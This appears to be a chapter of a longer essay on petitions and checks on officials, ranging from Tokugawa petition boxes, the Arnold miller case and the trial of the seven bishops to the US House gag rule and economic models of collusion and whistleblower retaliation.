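Yoshimune, who ruled Japan as shogun from 1716 to 1745, had run a petition box as lord of Wakayama before he introduced one in the capital, Edo, in 1721. People had long been leaving unsigned letters at the gates of government offices, some of them abusive. Negishi (2020), in *Did the Petition Box Reflect the People's Views in Politics?*, points out that Yoshimune began his edict by complaining about these letters and said that officials would ignore them from then on. Yoshimune offered the box as a lawful replacement.

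Its design dealt with several of the problems that Wu had left open:

- **Placement.** The box stood outside the shogunate's high court, where people could reach it without entering the castle or going through the office they were complaining about.
- **Lock and key.** Officials put the box out on three fixed days a month and carried it to the castle still locked. The shogun kept the key, had the box opened in front of him and read the letters himself.
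- **Name and address.** Every petitioner had to give both. Inspectors burned unsigned letters unopened.
- **Subjects.** The edict invited useful proposals, reports of misconduct by officials, and complaints about lawsuits that officials had delayed through laziness. It barred letters written for private gain or out of a grudge, rumours, lawsuits still in progress, and matters that the petitioner had not yet taken to the responsible office.

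These rules reduced the number of letters and discouraged false ones, but they also made it easier to punish honest petitioners. A farmer cheated by an official probably has a grudge, and may well have a lawsuit pending. Negishi found cases in the shogunate's collection of criminal precedents where people were punished for what they put in the box. All the cases involved forbidden subjects.

The best-known result is a hospital proposed by Ogawa Shōsen, a town doctor, where the sick poor could get free treatment. According to the Toyota Commemorative Museum of Industry and Technology, in *The "Red Beard" Doctor's Koishikawa Hospital*, it opened in 1722 with departments for internal medicine, surgery and eye diseases, and Ogawa ran it. SamuraiWiki (2014) also traces Edo's fire brigades to the box, but that can be only partly right, because the townspeople's brigades already existed in 1720.

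Negishi argues that the box was mostly a way to present the shogun as a ruler who listened. Yoshimune ignored or burned nearly all the proposals, and Negishi knows of only a few he adopted besides the hospital. Negishi thinks the box's real use was to control officials. Yoshimune was raising taxes, people blamed the officials who collected them, and the box let him punish those officials while appearing to be on the people's side.

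This is a fair criticism of the box as a source of policy. As a check on gatekeepers, though, the box worked if it brought the ruler complaints about officials. Even the hospital is weaker evidence of such a check, since few officials would have had a reason to hide Ogawa's proposal. Yoshimune could also investigate what he read, because he had created a small corps of secret agents who answered directly to him. Negishi notes that they mostly investigated the conduct of officials. Complaints about taxes were a harder problem, because they were really complaints about the shogun, and changing who opened the box could not make him act on them. Yoshimune did tolerate some criticism, however, and praised Yamashita Kōnai, a samurai without a lord, for sending in a long attack on his policies.

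### What people wrote in Tosa

The best evidence of what petitioners wrote comes from Tosa, a domain on the island of Shikoku, where a petition box stood outside Kōchi castle from 1759 to 1873. *Voices of dissatisfaction and change* (Roberts, 1998) begins with a villager named Kihei, who wrote to the lord in the year the box opened. Kihei said that officials were embezzling government money and had not improved since the lord called for reform a few months earlier. He also complained that samurai children wrecked crops for fun, and that the government managed forced labour badly and paid too little for it. People, he wrote, were blaming the officials' immorality for bad weather and for a fire that had destroyed the temple of the lord's ancestors.

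Kihei told the lord, "This is not a time to stop being angry." A letter like that would hardly have reached him through the offices it described. SamuraiWiki, summarising Roberts's research, reports that copies of nearly 150 petitions survive from the box's first twelve years, and that thousands still existed before the Second World War. The petitions came from almost every part of the domain, and often from whole villages, but not from women, children or outcastes.

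Delivering a petition took some courage, because the box stood deep in the samurai quarter, in a shelter where people waited to enter the castle on business. Petitioners officially had to give a name and address, but many said they were afraid to sign, and some used false names. The government seems to have kept unsigned letters and perhaps read them, and it very rarely punished anyone for a petition.

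Some of the first petitions criticised the box itself. The petitioners wanted anonymity and more boxes in other places. They also objected to the chief inspector opening the box once a month and taking the letters to the lord, because an inspector might be corrupt. The objection was sensible, and the lord could have met it by keeping the key, as Yoshimune did.

After the lord received the petitions, officials copied them and passed them round for comment. Several independent scholars whose advice impressed the lord got government posts. In the book that includes this chapter, Roberts also traces Tosa's later economic policy partly to merchants' ideas about the domain's prosperity. Circulating copies probably helped such ideas influence policy, because an idea that only the lord had read would have depended on his remembering it. It also meant that a corrupt official might read a complaint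 about himself, though this seems to have done petitioners in Tosa little harm.

Boxes elsewhere did not always last. *What Is This?* (Hiroshima Castle, 2020) records that the lord of Hiroshima set up fourteen in the town and countryside in 1712. By 1744 five were left in the countryside, by 1753 there was one, and in 1756 the domain removed that too. The boxes in the castle town stayed for more than a century longer, but a villager with a complaint now had to travel there.

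### The miller Arnold

Frederick II of Prussia, known as Frederick the Great, accepted petitions from anyone, so he did not need a box. Christian and Rosine Arnold paid Count Schmettau rent for a watermill near Pommerzig, in the east of the kingdom. They stopped paying, saying that since 1770 a neighbouring nobleman, Georg von Gersdorf, had been diverting the stream into his carp ponds, so that the mill could barely run in summer.

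Schmettau sued them in 1773 in his own manorial court, before a judge who worked for him, and won. The court seized their five cows, jailed Christian twice and in 1778 auctioned the mill. The buyer, apparently a front man, sold it to Gersdorf. Meanwhile the Arnolds sued in the royal courts. The provincial court at Küstrin ruled that Schmettau was not responsible for what Gersdorf did, and the Kammergericht, the high court in Berlin, agreed. A separate suit against Gersdorf failed in both courts in late 1779.

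The Arnolds had been petitioning Frederick since 1775, and the historian David Luebke argues that by 1779 their letters had convinced him. In August he received Christian Arnold, the miller, in person. The next day he appointed Heucking, an army colonel, and Neumann, a member of the Küstrin court, to investigate. They could not agree and wrote separate reports. Heucking supported the miller, Neumann supported the courts, and Frederick believed Heucking.

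Heucking may not have done the work himself. Christian Wilhelm von Dohm, a Prussian diplomat who greatly admired Frederick, wrote in his memoirs that a military lawyer on Heucking's staff did it. The Küstrin court had earlier struck this man off as an advocate for misconduct, and he wanted revenge. Naka (2004) notes in *Frederick II's Idea of Fairness and the Independence of the Judiciary* that Dohm gives no source for this. If Dohm was right, Frederick bypassed his judges to find the truth but relied on someone hostile to them.

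On 11 December 1779 Frederick summoned his chancellor, Maximilian von Fürst, and three judges of the Kammergericht. When Fürst tried to speak, Frederick dismissed him on the spot. He sent the judges to prison, ordered the arrest of others at Küstrin, and published his reasons in the newspapers. He declared that prince and peasant were equal before the law, and that a court that practised injustice was worse than a gang of thieves, because people could defend themselves against thieves.

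Naka points out that this statement is mostly about equality and barely covers the stream. Its reasoning also has a gap, because if rank should make no difference in court, a miller's loss to a nobleman does not show that the court was unfair. To show that, Frederick needed evidence about the water or the judges' conduct.

He then ordered the minister Karl Abraham von Zedlitz to have the criminal judges of the Kammergericht try their colleagues, and told him in advance that the sentence must be at least dismissal and imprisonment in a fortress. Ten judges signed a report on 26 December. They found that the Arnolds had confused the debt to Schmettau with the quarrel with Gersdorf in their petition. Gersdorf had restored a pond that existed in 1566, not dug a new one, and a deed from that year gave him the right to use it. The judges found no proof that the mill had lost water, and no bribery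 or bias in the courts.

Frederick suspected, with some reason, that the judges were protecting each other. He had asked members of a court to judge their own colleagues, and Naka notes that they worked only from the existing files and heard no new witnesses. Zedlitz agreed with the reviewing judges and refused to order a conviction. On 1 January 1780 Frederick himself sentenced six judges to lose their posts, spend a year in a fortress and compensate the Arnolds, who got their mill back. He did not punish Zedlitz, but the minister's refusal did not protect the judges, because Frederick's order did not need his agreement.

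The six left prison after about nine months. Frederick died in 1786, and his successor, Frederick William II, declared them innocent, restored them to office and had their money repaid. In his declaration, he blamed prejudiced and ill-intentioned people who had given the late king incomplete information. A higher tribunal later decided the dispute over the pond in Gersdorf's favour.

According to Dohm, people of every rank went to Fürst's house the day after his dismissal to show their sympathy. The Austrian ambassador remarked that in other countries the crowds visited the new minister. Historians still disagree about whether the Arnolds had a good legal case. Frederick's treatment of the judges was wrong either way, because even a mistaken judgment would not have shown that they were corrupt. Some scholars now see the affair as a step towards judicial independence, since it made many Prussians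 think about why judges needed protection from the king.

### Does personal reading solve the problem?

Rulers have good reason to read petitions themselves. The easiest way for a gatekeeper to block a complaint is to keep it from arriving, which is much harder when the ruler holds the key to the petition box. Kihei's complaints about embezzlement and the Arnolds' complaints about the courts would have had little chance of reaching the ruler if the officials concerned had decided what to forward. Officials may also behave better when they know that anyone can write to the ruler, even if few people do.

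But keeping the process free of interference takes constant work. By the 830s, people who used the Tang petition box first had to show a copy to the official in charge, who could turn away anything he found strange or impractical. When Li Zhongmin took over the post, he searched the files and found no edict authorising this. He argued that it defeated the purpose of the box, and the emperor ended the practice. Heshen later weakened the Qing secret reports in a similar way by demanding copies.

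A ruler also cannot read everything. Frederick's intervention in the Arnold case encouraged other people to petition him. A man who had been in Berlin at the time remembered as many as a hundred peasants standing under the king's windows, holding up petitions and shouting that they had suffered worse than the Arnolds. Losing parties cited the case and appealed straight to the king, and for a while the courts struggled to enforce their judgments. *Junkers' Faithless Servants*, a study of peasant insubordination in Brandenburg-Prussia, quotes a royal proclamation of July 1787 that complained of multiplying lawsuits between landlords and villagers and blamed shady petition-writers for encouraging them. The Arnold case was probably only one cause of the increase. Yoshimune's restrictions kept the number of petitions down, partly by sending people back to the offices they distrusted.

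Whether people make false accusations depends largely on what a letter can lead to. Wu's informers risked nothing, and their reports led to arrest and torture. Petitioners in Tosa also seem to have risked little, even when they didn't sign, but their petitions usually led to a discussion among officials. A domain that doesn't jail anyone on the basis of a letter alone can safely read unsigned ones. Requiring a name, as Yoshimune did, makes more sense when a letter may lead directly to punishment, provided the ruler also protects people who were honestly mistaken.

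The greatest weakness of reading petitions personally is that the ruler learns only what the petitioner claims. To check the claim, the ruler has to send an investigator, who then controls what the ruler knows. Wu relied on frightened attendants, and Frederick on an officer whose assistant may have hated the court. A gatekeeper who no longer controls the letters can still influence the inquiry, where interference is harder to notice because the ruler chose the investigator.

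Ikeda Mitsumasa, lord of Okayama, managed this better. He set up a petition box in 1654 after floods caused hardship in his domain. SamuraiWiki reports that he met some of the petitioners himself and sent his adviser Kumazawa Banzan into the countryside to investigate complaints. An adviser can also be wrong or biased, so it helps to have more than one and to let the accused reply before any irreversible penalty.

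It also helps if someone other than the ruler can correct the ruler's mistakes. The Arnolds could appeal from Küstrin to Berlin, but the judges could not appeal Frederick's decision to anyone. Dohm repeats a rumour that Heucking later told the king his report had been wrong. Dohm also says Frederick believed that a king who publicly reversed a decision would lose authority, so he preferred to repair his mistakes in private. As a result, no one cleared the judges' names until after Frederick died. Yet in 1779 Frederick already had two contradictory reports, and he could have sent a third person to look at the stream.

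## The legal right to petition: England and the United States

A subject who petitioned Frederick II or Yoshimune depended on the ruler's goodwill, both to have the complaint read and to escape punishment for writing it. In 1689 the English Parliament made protection from such punishment a legal right, because James II had put seven bishops on trial for handing him a petition.

### The seven bishops

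James was a Catholic ruling a mostly Protestant country. In 1687, and again in April 1688, he issued a declaration suspending, on his own authority, the laws Parliament had passed to punish Catholics and Protestant dissenters for their worship. In May 1688 he ordered the bishops to distribute the declaration and the clergy to read it aloud in church, starting in London on 20 May.

On 18 May the archbishop of Canterbury and six bishops petitioned James not to insist. They wrote that they were obedient to him and sympathetic to dissenters, but that the declaration relied on a power to set laws aside, which Parliament had often declared illegal. Within hours, printed copies were circulating in London.

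James sent the bishops to the Tower, and his lawyers charged them with writing a "seditious Libel under pretence of a Petition", in the words of the trial report reproduced by Linguistic DNA. The case nearly collapsed on 29 June because the prosecution could not prove that the bishops had given the paper to the king. Chief Justice Wright was about to direct an acquittal when one of the bishops' lawyers interrupted him. The prosecution used the delay to bring in the lord president of the council, who testified that he had arranged the bishops' audience.

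The court then had to decide whether a petition could be a libel. University of Chicago Press' *Trial of the Seven Bishops for Publishing a Libel* reproduces the closing speeches and the judges' opinions. The solicitor general argued that any writing that slandered the government was a libel, whether or not it was true, and that telling the king to his face that he had acted illegally was clearly slander. He said only Parliament could question the king's orders, so the bishops should have "acquiesced till the meeting of the parliament". People in the courtroom hissed at this. Another prosecutor said that calling a libel a petition did not excuse it, any more than publishing it as a book would have.

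The four judges disagreed. Wright accepted that the bishops could petition the king, but not so critically, and he held that anything that stirred up the people was a libel. Sir Richard Allybone thought private people had no business writing about the government at all, although they could petition about their own interests.

Sir Richard Holloway asked what the bishops could have done if they were not allowed to petition, and said that petitioning was every subject's birthright. Sir John Powell pointed out that Parliament would have met too late, because the declaration had to go out by a fixed date, and that people would have blamed the bishops for sullenness if they had refused without giving a reason. He said that a libel had to be false, malicious and likely to cause sedition, and that the petition was not false, because he could find no case in English law that gave the king a power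 to set laws aside. He told the jury that if the king had such a power, "there will need no parliament".

The prosecution was right that someone could disguise a malicious attack as a petition. But the bishops could not explain their refusal without saying that the order was unlawful. If criticising the government had been enough to make a petition a libel, subjects could have asked the king for little except favours.

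The judges split two against two, so the jury had to choose. A ruling of 1670, reproduced in *Records of Judicial Cases (1670-88)*, had established that judges could not fine or imprison jurors for their verdict. The jurors stayed together all night without fire or candle. According to a well-known story, the last to agree was the man who brewed the king's beer. At about ten the next morning, the jury found the bishops not guilty.

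James heard soldiers cheering the news at their camp on Hounslow Heath. He dismissed Holloway and Powell at once, but he could not overturn the jury's verdict. The Act of Settlement, which later protected judges from dismissal at will, was still thirteen years away. Most of the clergy ignored his order, and the declaration was read in only about two hundred churches in England. In July and again in August, his church commissioners demanded lists of the clergy who had refused, with little success, and James dissolved the commission in October. By the end of the year he had fled the country, and his Dutch son-in-law soon took the throne as William III.

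### The clause of 1689

*The English Bill of Rights* declares that subjects have a right to petition the king, and that "all commitments [imprisonments] and prosecutions for such petitioning are illegal". Scotland adopted almost the same words in its *Claim of Right Act 1689*.

The petition clause of the 1689 Bill of Rights protects petitioners from prosecution, but it does not require the king to receive, read or answer a petition. This makes sense as a response to 1688, when James II let a group of bishops in and read their petition immediately, but later had them prosecuted for seditious libel.

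It also covers only petitions to the king. In 1701 five men from Kent brought the House of Commons a petition urging it to vote money for William III's alliances against France. The Commons, though elected, called the petition seditious and jailed the men.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, is broader. It forbids Congress to make any law abridging the people's right to petition "the government". It does not mention a reply either, but in Democracy Paradox's *Daniel Carpenter Revisits the Petition in 19th Century America* (2021), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter explains that Americans expected a legislature to read a petition and respond, even if the answer was no. A legislature that failed to do so faced no legal penalty, but it broke a custom that people took very seriously.

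### The House stops listening

In the 1830s the House of Representatives set aside the first thirty days of each session, and every Monday after that, for members to present petitions. The American Anti-Slavery Society spent the summer of 1835 posting pamphlets to the South, where postmasters confiscated and destroyed them. Late that year it decided to use the House's petition days instead, and organised petitions asking Congress to abolish slavery in the District of Columbia, the one place where the Constitution clearly gave it the power to do so.

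Jenkins and Stewart (2003), in *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics*, write that the House had usually sent controversial petitions to a committee, printed them and then ignored them. Some southern members wanted a stronger response, and one moved that the House refuse to receive antislavery petitions. Vice-President Martin Van Buren wanted to keep slavery from dividing northern and southern Democrats, so he encouraged a compromise. The House would accept the petitions but "lay them on the table", setting them aside without reading, printing or discussing them. Opponents called this the gag rule.

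The first version lapsed at the end of the session, so the House had to keep renewing it, and it made the rule stricter over time:

| Date | Vote | What the House adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 1836 | 117–68 | Petitions about slavery go straight to the table |
| 18 January 1837 | 129–69 | The same rule |
| 21 December 1837 | 122–74 | An extension to slavery in the territories |
| 12 December 1838 | 126–78 | A declaration that Congress has no power to abolish slavery in the District or the territories, with the same treatment of petitions |
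| 28 January 1840 | 114–108 | A standing rule against receiving antislavery petitions at all |

The 1840 gag rule passed by only six votes. Jenkins and Stewart estimate that it lost about twenty supporters because it required the House to refuse to receive petitions rather than table them.

### Adams and the rules

The leading opponent of the gag was John Quincy Adams, a former president who had returned to Congress as a representative from Massachusetts. The day after the first gag passed, he tried to add to the House journal a statement that the gag violated the Constitution, House rules and his constituents' rights. According to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives, Adams thought the right to petition belonged to slaves as well as free people, and that Congress ought to accept their petitions even when it had no plans to do what they asked.

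Adams could not debate the petitions, but he could ask questions about procedure, so he presented them one at a time and asked the Speaker whether the gag covered each one. The Speaker could hardly answer without learning what the petition was about. In February 1837 Adams asked about a petition that appeared to come from slaves. Furious southern members moved to censure him before they found out that it asked Congress not to abolish slavery. The censure failed, but the House voted that slaves had no right to petition it.

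In January 1842 John Quincy Adams submitted a petition, supposedly from a group in Georgia, to remove him as chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee. This gave him an excuse to defend himself, and so to talk about slavery. According to the U.S. House of Representatives, historians doubt the petition was genuine. On 24 January he presented another, in which forty-six citizens of Haverhill, Massachusetts, asked Congress to dissolve the Union because the South cost too much (Milestone Documents, *John Quincy Adams*).

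Adams's opponents again moved to censure him. The House had to let a member facing censure defend himself, so Adams spoke about slavery and the right of petition for much of the next two weeks. On 7 February he offered to stop if the House dropped the matter for good, and it voted 106 to 93 to table the censure. Milestone Documents records that the House still refused the Haverhill petition. Adams had won the debate, but his methods depended on a member who was famous, stubborn and very good at procedure, and the forty-six people in Haverhill could not have used them on their own.

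### What happened to the petitions

The gag did not discourage petitioners at first. Carpenter and Moore (2014), in *When Canvassers Became Activists*, collected 8,647 surviving petitions about slavery sent to the House between 1833 and 1845. Only 159 date from the two Congresses before March 1837, but 5,437 date from the following one, which sat until 1839. The number then fell to 1,601, 809 and 665 in the next three Congresses.

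The earliest figure is too low. The committee that proposed the gag counted 176 petitions in early 1836 alone, and abolitionists put the number at 500 or more. The increase was large even by the abolitionists' count, but the gag was only one of its causes. The Anti-Slavery Society was growing fast, and the sisters Sarah and Angelina Grimké were touring the North urging women to collect signatures. Texas, which had slavery and wanted to join the Union, was the subject of 2,657 of the petitions.

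What people were willing to sign is better evidence. About a fifth of the petitions, 1,852, protested against the gag itself. Deborah Weston, who collected signatures in Massachusetts, wrote to her sister in February 1840 that she had found only 25 women to sign one petition but already had 82 for the "gag" petition. A parallel petition for men had about 250 names, with "scarcely anyone refusing". Many northerners who cared little about slavery evidently objected to petitions being ignored.

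The gag rule mattered especially to women, who could not vote and had few other ways to influence Congress. Carpenter and Moore found that petitions women took to other women collected at least about 50 percent more signatures than other petitions in the same places. Several of the women who collected these signatures later helped start the campaign for women's suffrage.

### Petitions or party politics?

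The House repealed the gag rule by 108 votes to 80 on 3 December 1844. By then, the number of petitions had been falling for five years, which suggests that changes in the parties contributed more to the repeal than petitions did.

Jenkins and Stewart's analysis of the votes supports part of this. Few members changed their minds. Northern Democrats, whose votes had kept the gag rule in place, voted 55 to 29 against it in 1844 because most of them were new. The newcomers favoured repeal by 51 to 21, while those who had sat in the previous Congress voted 8 to 4 to keep the rule.

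The gag fell in 1844 after northern voters had elected a different kind of Democrat. A change of party control alone cannot explain its repeal, because the gag was mainly a Democratic policy, yet it survived the Whig majority elected in 1840 and ended after the Democrats had won the House back. In June 1841 Adams persuaded the Whig House to drop it by a vote of 121 to 95, but a week later members voted 104 to 102 to reconsider.

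Those Democrats faced more pressure from opponents of slavery. Their districts averaged 3.1 Anti-Slavery Society chapters, compared with 2.4 for the returning members. The new Liberty Party, founded by abolitionists in 1840, ran against 56% of the newcomers and 43% of the returning members. Its candidates rarely won more than 5% of the vote, but in fifteen northern races their share was larger than the gap between the Democrat and the Whig.

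Petitions probably helped to build this pressure. Carpenter told Democracy Paradox that the places that sent petitions against the gag were very often where the Liberty Party and its successor, the Free Soil Party, organised over the next ten years. *Petitions Above Party* (Carpenter and Blackhawk, 2023) points out that petitioning peaked in 1837–39, when the Democrats were firmly in control and the party system was stable, and that the established parties do not seem to have organised it. That rules out the idea that petitions were just a by-product of party competition. It doesn't prove that petitions created the later parties, since a town full of abolitionists would have produced both.

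Petitions most likely changed the House indirectly, through elections. Collecting signatures showed abolitionists which neighbours supported them and gave them a grievance that moderate voters shared. Those voters could then threaten northern Democrats with defeat, so the petitioners helped create the party pressures that led to the gag's repeal.

Repeal meant only that the House would receive the petitions again. Congress did not abolish slavery in the District of Columbia until 1862, during the Civil War.

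### No duty to listen

In 1984 the US Supreme Court considered whether the Constitution obliges the government to listen. A Minnesota law required public colleges to discuss policy with their teaching staff, but only through representatives chosen by the union. Twenty non-union instructors argued that this violated their rights. Instructors could still write to the college board, and often did, but these twenty wanted a place in the official meetings.

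In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the board by six votes to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the rights to speak, associate and petition do not require policymakers "to listen or respond". She reasoned that government makes so many decisions affecting so many people that it would probably stop functioning if the Constitution dictated whom it had to hear, and that judges would have no workable way to enforce such a rule. In her view, people who thought officials unresponsive should express this "principally at the polls". The opinion also repeated a 1979 ruling that a public employer may ignore its employees' union but may not retaliate against employees who petition.

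Justice William Brennan dissented in *Minnesota Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984). According to Vile (2009), he argued that teachers should not have to join a union to get their views heard, and that shutting them out harmed academic freedom.

History gives some support to the view that a right to petition should include a right to an answer. Carpenter says that more than half the laws passed by Virginia's assembly in the late colonial period began as petitions, which could not have happened if the assembly had left them unread. But this was custom, and O'Connor was right that a court would struggle to decide how carefully a legislature must read something. A legislature can still impose the duty on itself. Minnesota had done so by requiring the meetings, and Korea's five-day limit for petitions sent on by the king was a similar rule.

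O'Connor's advice to complain at the polls is less useful to people who cannot vote. Most of the women who signed petitions in the 1830s could never vote against the gag rule. A court applying Knight's reasoning in 1836 would probably have left the gag rule in place, although Knight did not concern a legislature that refused petitions on one subject.

### A right compared with a favour

A ruler who chooses to read petitions can give people more than the law gave the English bishops or the American abolitionists. Ogawa got his hospital and the Arnolds got their mill back, while thousands of antislavery petitions achieved nothing directly. But a legal right doesn't disappear when the ruler gets annoyed. The lord of Hiroshima could remove his petition boxes from the countryside without asking anyone, whereas James could not make the jurors convict the bishops, and the House could not stop people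 from signing petitions, printing newspapers or voting for the Liberty Party.

The written guarantee did little without these outside supports. In 1688 the jury acquitted the bishops even though there was no petition clause. In the 1830s the First Amendment applied to the whole United States, but Carpenter and Moore found only a handful of antislavery petitions to the House from the South. Many white southerners supported slavery and would not have signed one. Those who opposed it lived where postmasters destroyed abolitionist papers and where speaking against slavery could be illegal or dangerous. Enslaved people, who had the strongest grievance, could not vote or sit on a jury, and when the House declared in 1837 that they had no right to petition, they had no court or election in which to challenge the decision.

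## Models of collusion, retaliation and overload

Many of these checks failed in similar ways, although the courts that used them often had no contact with each other. Inspectors sided with the people they inspected, accusers suffered for speaking up, and offices received more complaints than they could read. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problems since the 1980s, mostly in factories, police forces and government agencies. Their models are far simpler than any royal court, but they make it possible to calculate how large a reward or how many signatures a check would need.

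In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, and argue that real authority depends on who has the information. The Tianqi emperor, for example, kept all his formal authority while his favourite, Wei Zhongxian, ran the government. A ruler can have somebody watch the favourite and report back, but the watcher and the favourite can make a deal.

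### The price of silence

The French economist Jean Tirole analysed such deals in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an agent does the work, a principal wants it done well but can't see how hard the agent is trying, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In a censorate, the minister is the agent, the censor is the supervisor and the emperor is the principal.

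In an earlier version, Tirole (1985) gives the example of a factory worker who makes some faulty pieces. An engineer tests a sample and tells the owner how many are faulty. If the worker and the engineer can't make private deals, the owner only has to pay the engineer a fixed salary, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. The owner can then cut the worker's pay after a bad report. But if private deals are possible, the worker can offer the engineer part of the pay that a good report would save. A fixed salary is then no longer enough, because the engineer earns more by lying. In the extreme case where the owner can see only that the pieces arrived, the engineer's reports are worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

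An inspector reports honestly only if the reward for reporting is larger than the largest bribe the official can pay. Suppose an official has embezzled 1,000 silver coins, and an honest report would cost him that money plus a fine of 500. He would pay up to 1,500 for silence, so the inspector's reward has to be more than 1,500. Raising the fine to 2,000 may deter some officials from embezzling, but a guilty one would then pay up to 3,000 for silence. Unless the reward rises too, a heavier fine may mostly produce bigger bribes.

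Tirole expected most of these transfers to be something other than money. Cui Chengxiu, the censor who went to Wei for protection, became minister of war and head of the censorate. A favourite who controls appointments can use the emperor's own offices to offer a junior censor more than the emperor normally would.

Large rewards for accusations also attract false ones, as Empress Wu found. Such rewards are much safer when the ruler can check the charge, as Kangxi could with the order that Mingzhu altered.

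Another approach is to make collusive deals harder to keep. People who expect to work together for years can trade favours without a contract, since each can punish the other for breaking a promise. As evidence that supervisors side with their subordinates, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually protected their workers. Tirole thought the risk of long-term collusion helped explain why governments use independent civil servants who move between posts. The same reasoning supports the Ming practice of moving censors in and out of the censorate, though new censors need time to learn where to look for wrongdoing.

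*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a form of collusion in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to look. Such a deal is presumably harder to prove than a false report, because a supervisor who never looked has no evidence to hide.

### How many signatures?

A ruler who doubts one supervisor can require several people to approve an act. If each signer refuses a bad act with probability *q*, and they decide independently, the chance that all *n* approve it is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With a 30% chance of refusal, one signer passes 70% of bad acts, and three independent signers pass 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If one patron chooses all three and they decide alike, they pass 70%, the same as one signer.

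Real signers usually fall somewhere in between. The middle column below assumes that they follow their patron's view half the time and decide independently the other half:

| Signers | Bad acts passed: independent | Alike half the time | Always alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 52% | 70% |
| 9 | 4% | 37% | 70% |

The middle figure never falls below 35%, however many signers the ruler adds. Making three signers fully independent would achieve more than adding six who are half independent.

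Seven ministers signed the July Ordinances of 1830. If each had a 30% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance of getting all seven signatures would have been about 8%. But Charles X had already replaced the two ministers most likely to refuse, which weakened countersignature as a check. It was similarly weak in Weimar Germany when the chancellor owed his post to the president.

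The formula also assumes that people are as careful in a group as they are alone. The Song reviewers who left bad edicts for the drafters and censors to deal with were less careful. If three signers each relax because the other two are there, and each one's chance of refusing a bad act falls from 30% to 10%, together they pass 73% of bad acts, slightly more than the 70% that one careful signer would pass.

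Extra signers also block good acts. If each of nine independent signers wrongly refuses 5% of good acts, about 37% of those acts fail. A ruler at war might reasonably find that unacceptable.

### When an investigation exposes the complainant

In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2014), Chassang and Padró i Miquel ask how a principal should respond to complaints when the accused can retaliate. In their basic model, only one witness knows whether an official is corrupt. The official can't see whether the witness has complained, but he can see whether an investigation starts, and he can threaten beforehand to hurt the witness if one does.

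If a principal investigates whenever someone complains and never otherwise, every investigation proves to the official that the witness complained. The official can therefore threaten to retaliate against the witness for complaining. If the threat works, the official never has to carry it out, because there is no complaint and no investigation. A principal who acts only on complaints may therefore stop receiving them.

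Chassang and Padró i Miquel's answer is for the principal to investigate sometimes even without a complaint. Suppose 20 of 100 cases involve a complaint, and the principal investigates 80% of those and 30% of the rest. That makes 16 investigations with a complaint and 24 without. Only 40% of investigations then follow a complaint, compared with 100% if the principal acted on complaints alone.

A vindictive official can still punish the witness on suspicion. But silence no longer guarantees the witness's safety, and to keep the threat believable, the official must sometimes punish people who obeyed him.

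The payoffs from one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's illustrations show how much difference this can make. Corruption is worth 5 to the official, and an investigation costs him 10 if he is guilty. The witness gains 4 from an investigation that follows an honest complaint, but only 1 from an investigation that follows silence. Each unit of harm to the witness costs the official 20. Two policies that investigate the same share of complaints then have opposite results:

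- **80% of complaints, 2% of other cases.** Threatening slightly more than 4 units of harm silences the witness. The official faces an investigation only 2% of the time, so the investigation and the retaliation together cost him about 1.8 on average. He stays corrupt.
- **80% of complaints, 30% of other cases.** The threat now has to reach 5.8 units, and he would have to carry it out 30% of the time, at an average total cost of about 38. Letting the witness complain would cost him only 8, so threats don't pay. But 8 is more than the 5 he gains from corruption, so he stays honest.

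Even 30% is more than the principal needs. With these payoffs, investigating half of all complaints and about 5% of other cases would be just enough to keep the official honest. Nobody knows what these payoffs are in a real government, but the calculation suggests that a few investigations without a complaint can protect complainants a great deal.

These investigations have drawbacks. In the 100 cases above, the principal investigates 24 people whom nobody accused and ignores 4 complaints. If an investigation also harms honest officials, officials have less reason to be honest, and corruption could rise. People with a grudge can also lie more easily when nobody can be sure that they complained.

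Anonymity often protects complainants less than people expect, because few others know about the offence. If only a police officer's partner saw him misbehave on patrol, leaving the partner's name off the report does not conceal who made it. Guo Xiu lacked even this limited protection, since he accused Mingzhu under his own name, and he later spent eleven years out of office.

Retaliation also makes a lack of complaints hard to interpret. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, under a single investigation policy, any rate of complaints is compatible with any amount of corruption. The drop in criticism from Qing censors after 1800 could therefore mean that officials behaved better or that censors were afraid. A principal can learn more by raising the rates of investigation with and without a complaint in the same proportion, so that an investigation reveals no more than before about whether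 the witness complained. If complaints then fall from 12% of cases to 7%, corruption has fallen by at least five percentage points.

Having several possible accusers doesn't always help either. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) finds that when the punishment for abuse is very heavy, each victim has more reason to report if others are likely to do so. Reports may then depend more on what victims expect from each other than on what happened, and become almost uninformative. One remedy the paper proposes is a lighter punishment. More than seventy officials followed Yang Lian in accusing Wei, but their number was weaker evidence against him than it seemed if some joined mainly because others had.

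### Asking garment workers about harassment

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested part of this theory with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. An outside research institute telephoned 2,245 workers from two factories while they were off work and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

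Some workers answered directly. For others, the system kept every "yes" but changed 20% of the "no" answers to "yes", and the interviewers explained this beforehand. A worker whose "yes" leaked could then plausibly say that the system had changed the answer. The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine combinations of this method and two others: friendly conversation before the sensitive questions, and not asking which team the worker was on.

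Because the researchers knew how many answers the system had changed, they could still estimate the true total. If 26% of the recorded answers are "yes", they subtract 20 percentage points and divide by 0.8, which gives an estimate of 7.5%.

| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase from changing answers | Teams with at least one victim | Of those teams, share with two or more |
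|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 72% | 17% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 25% | 14% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 40% | 8% |

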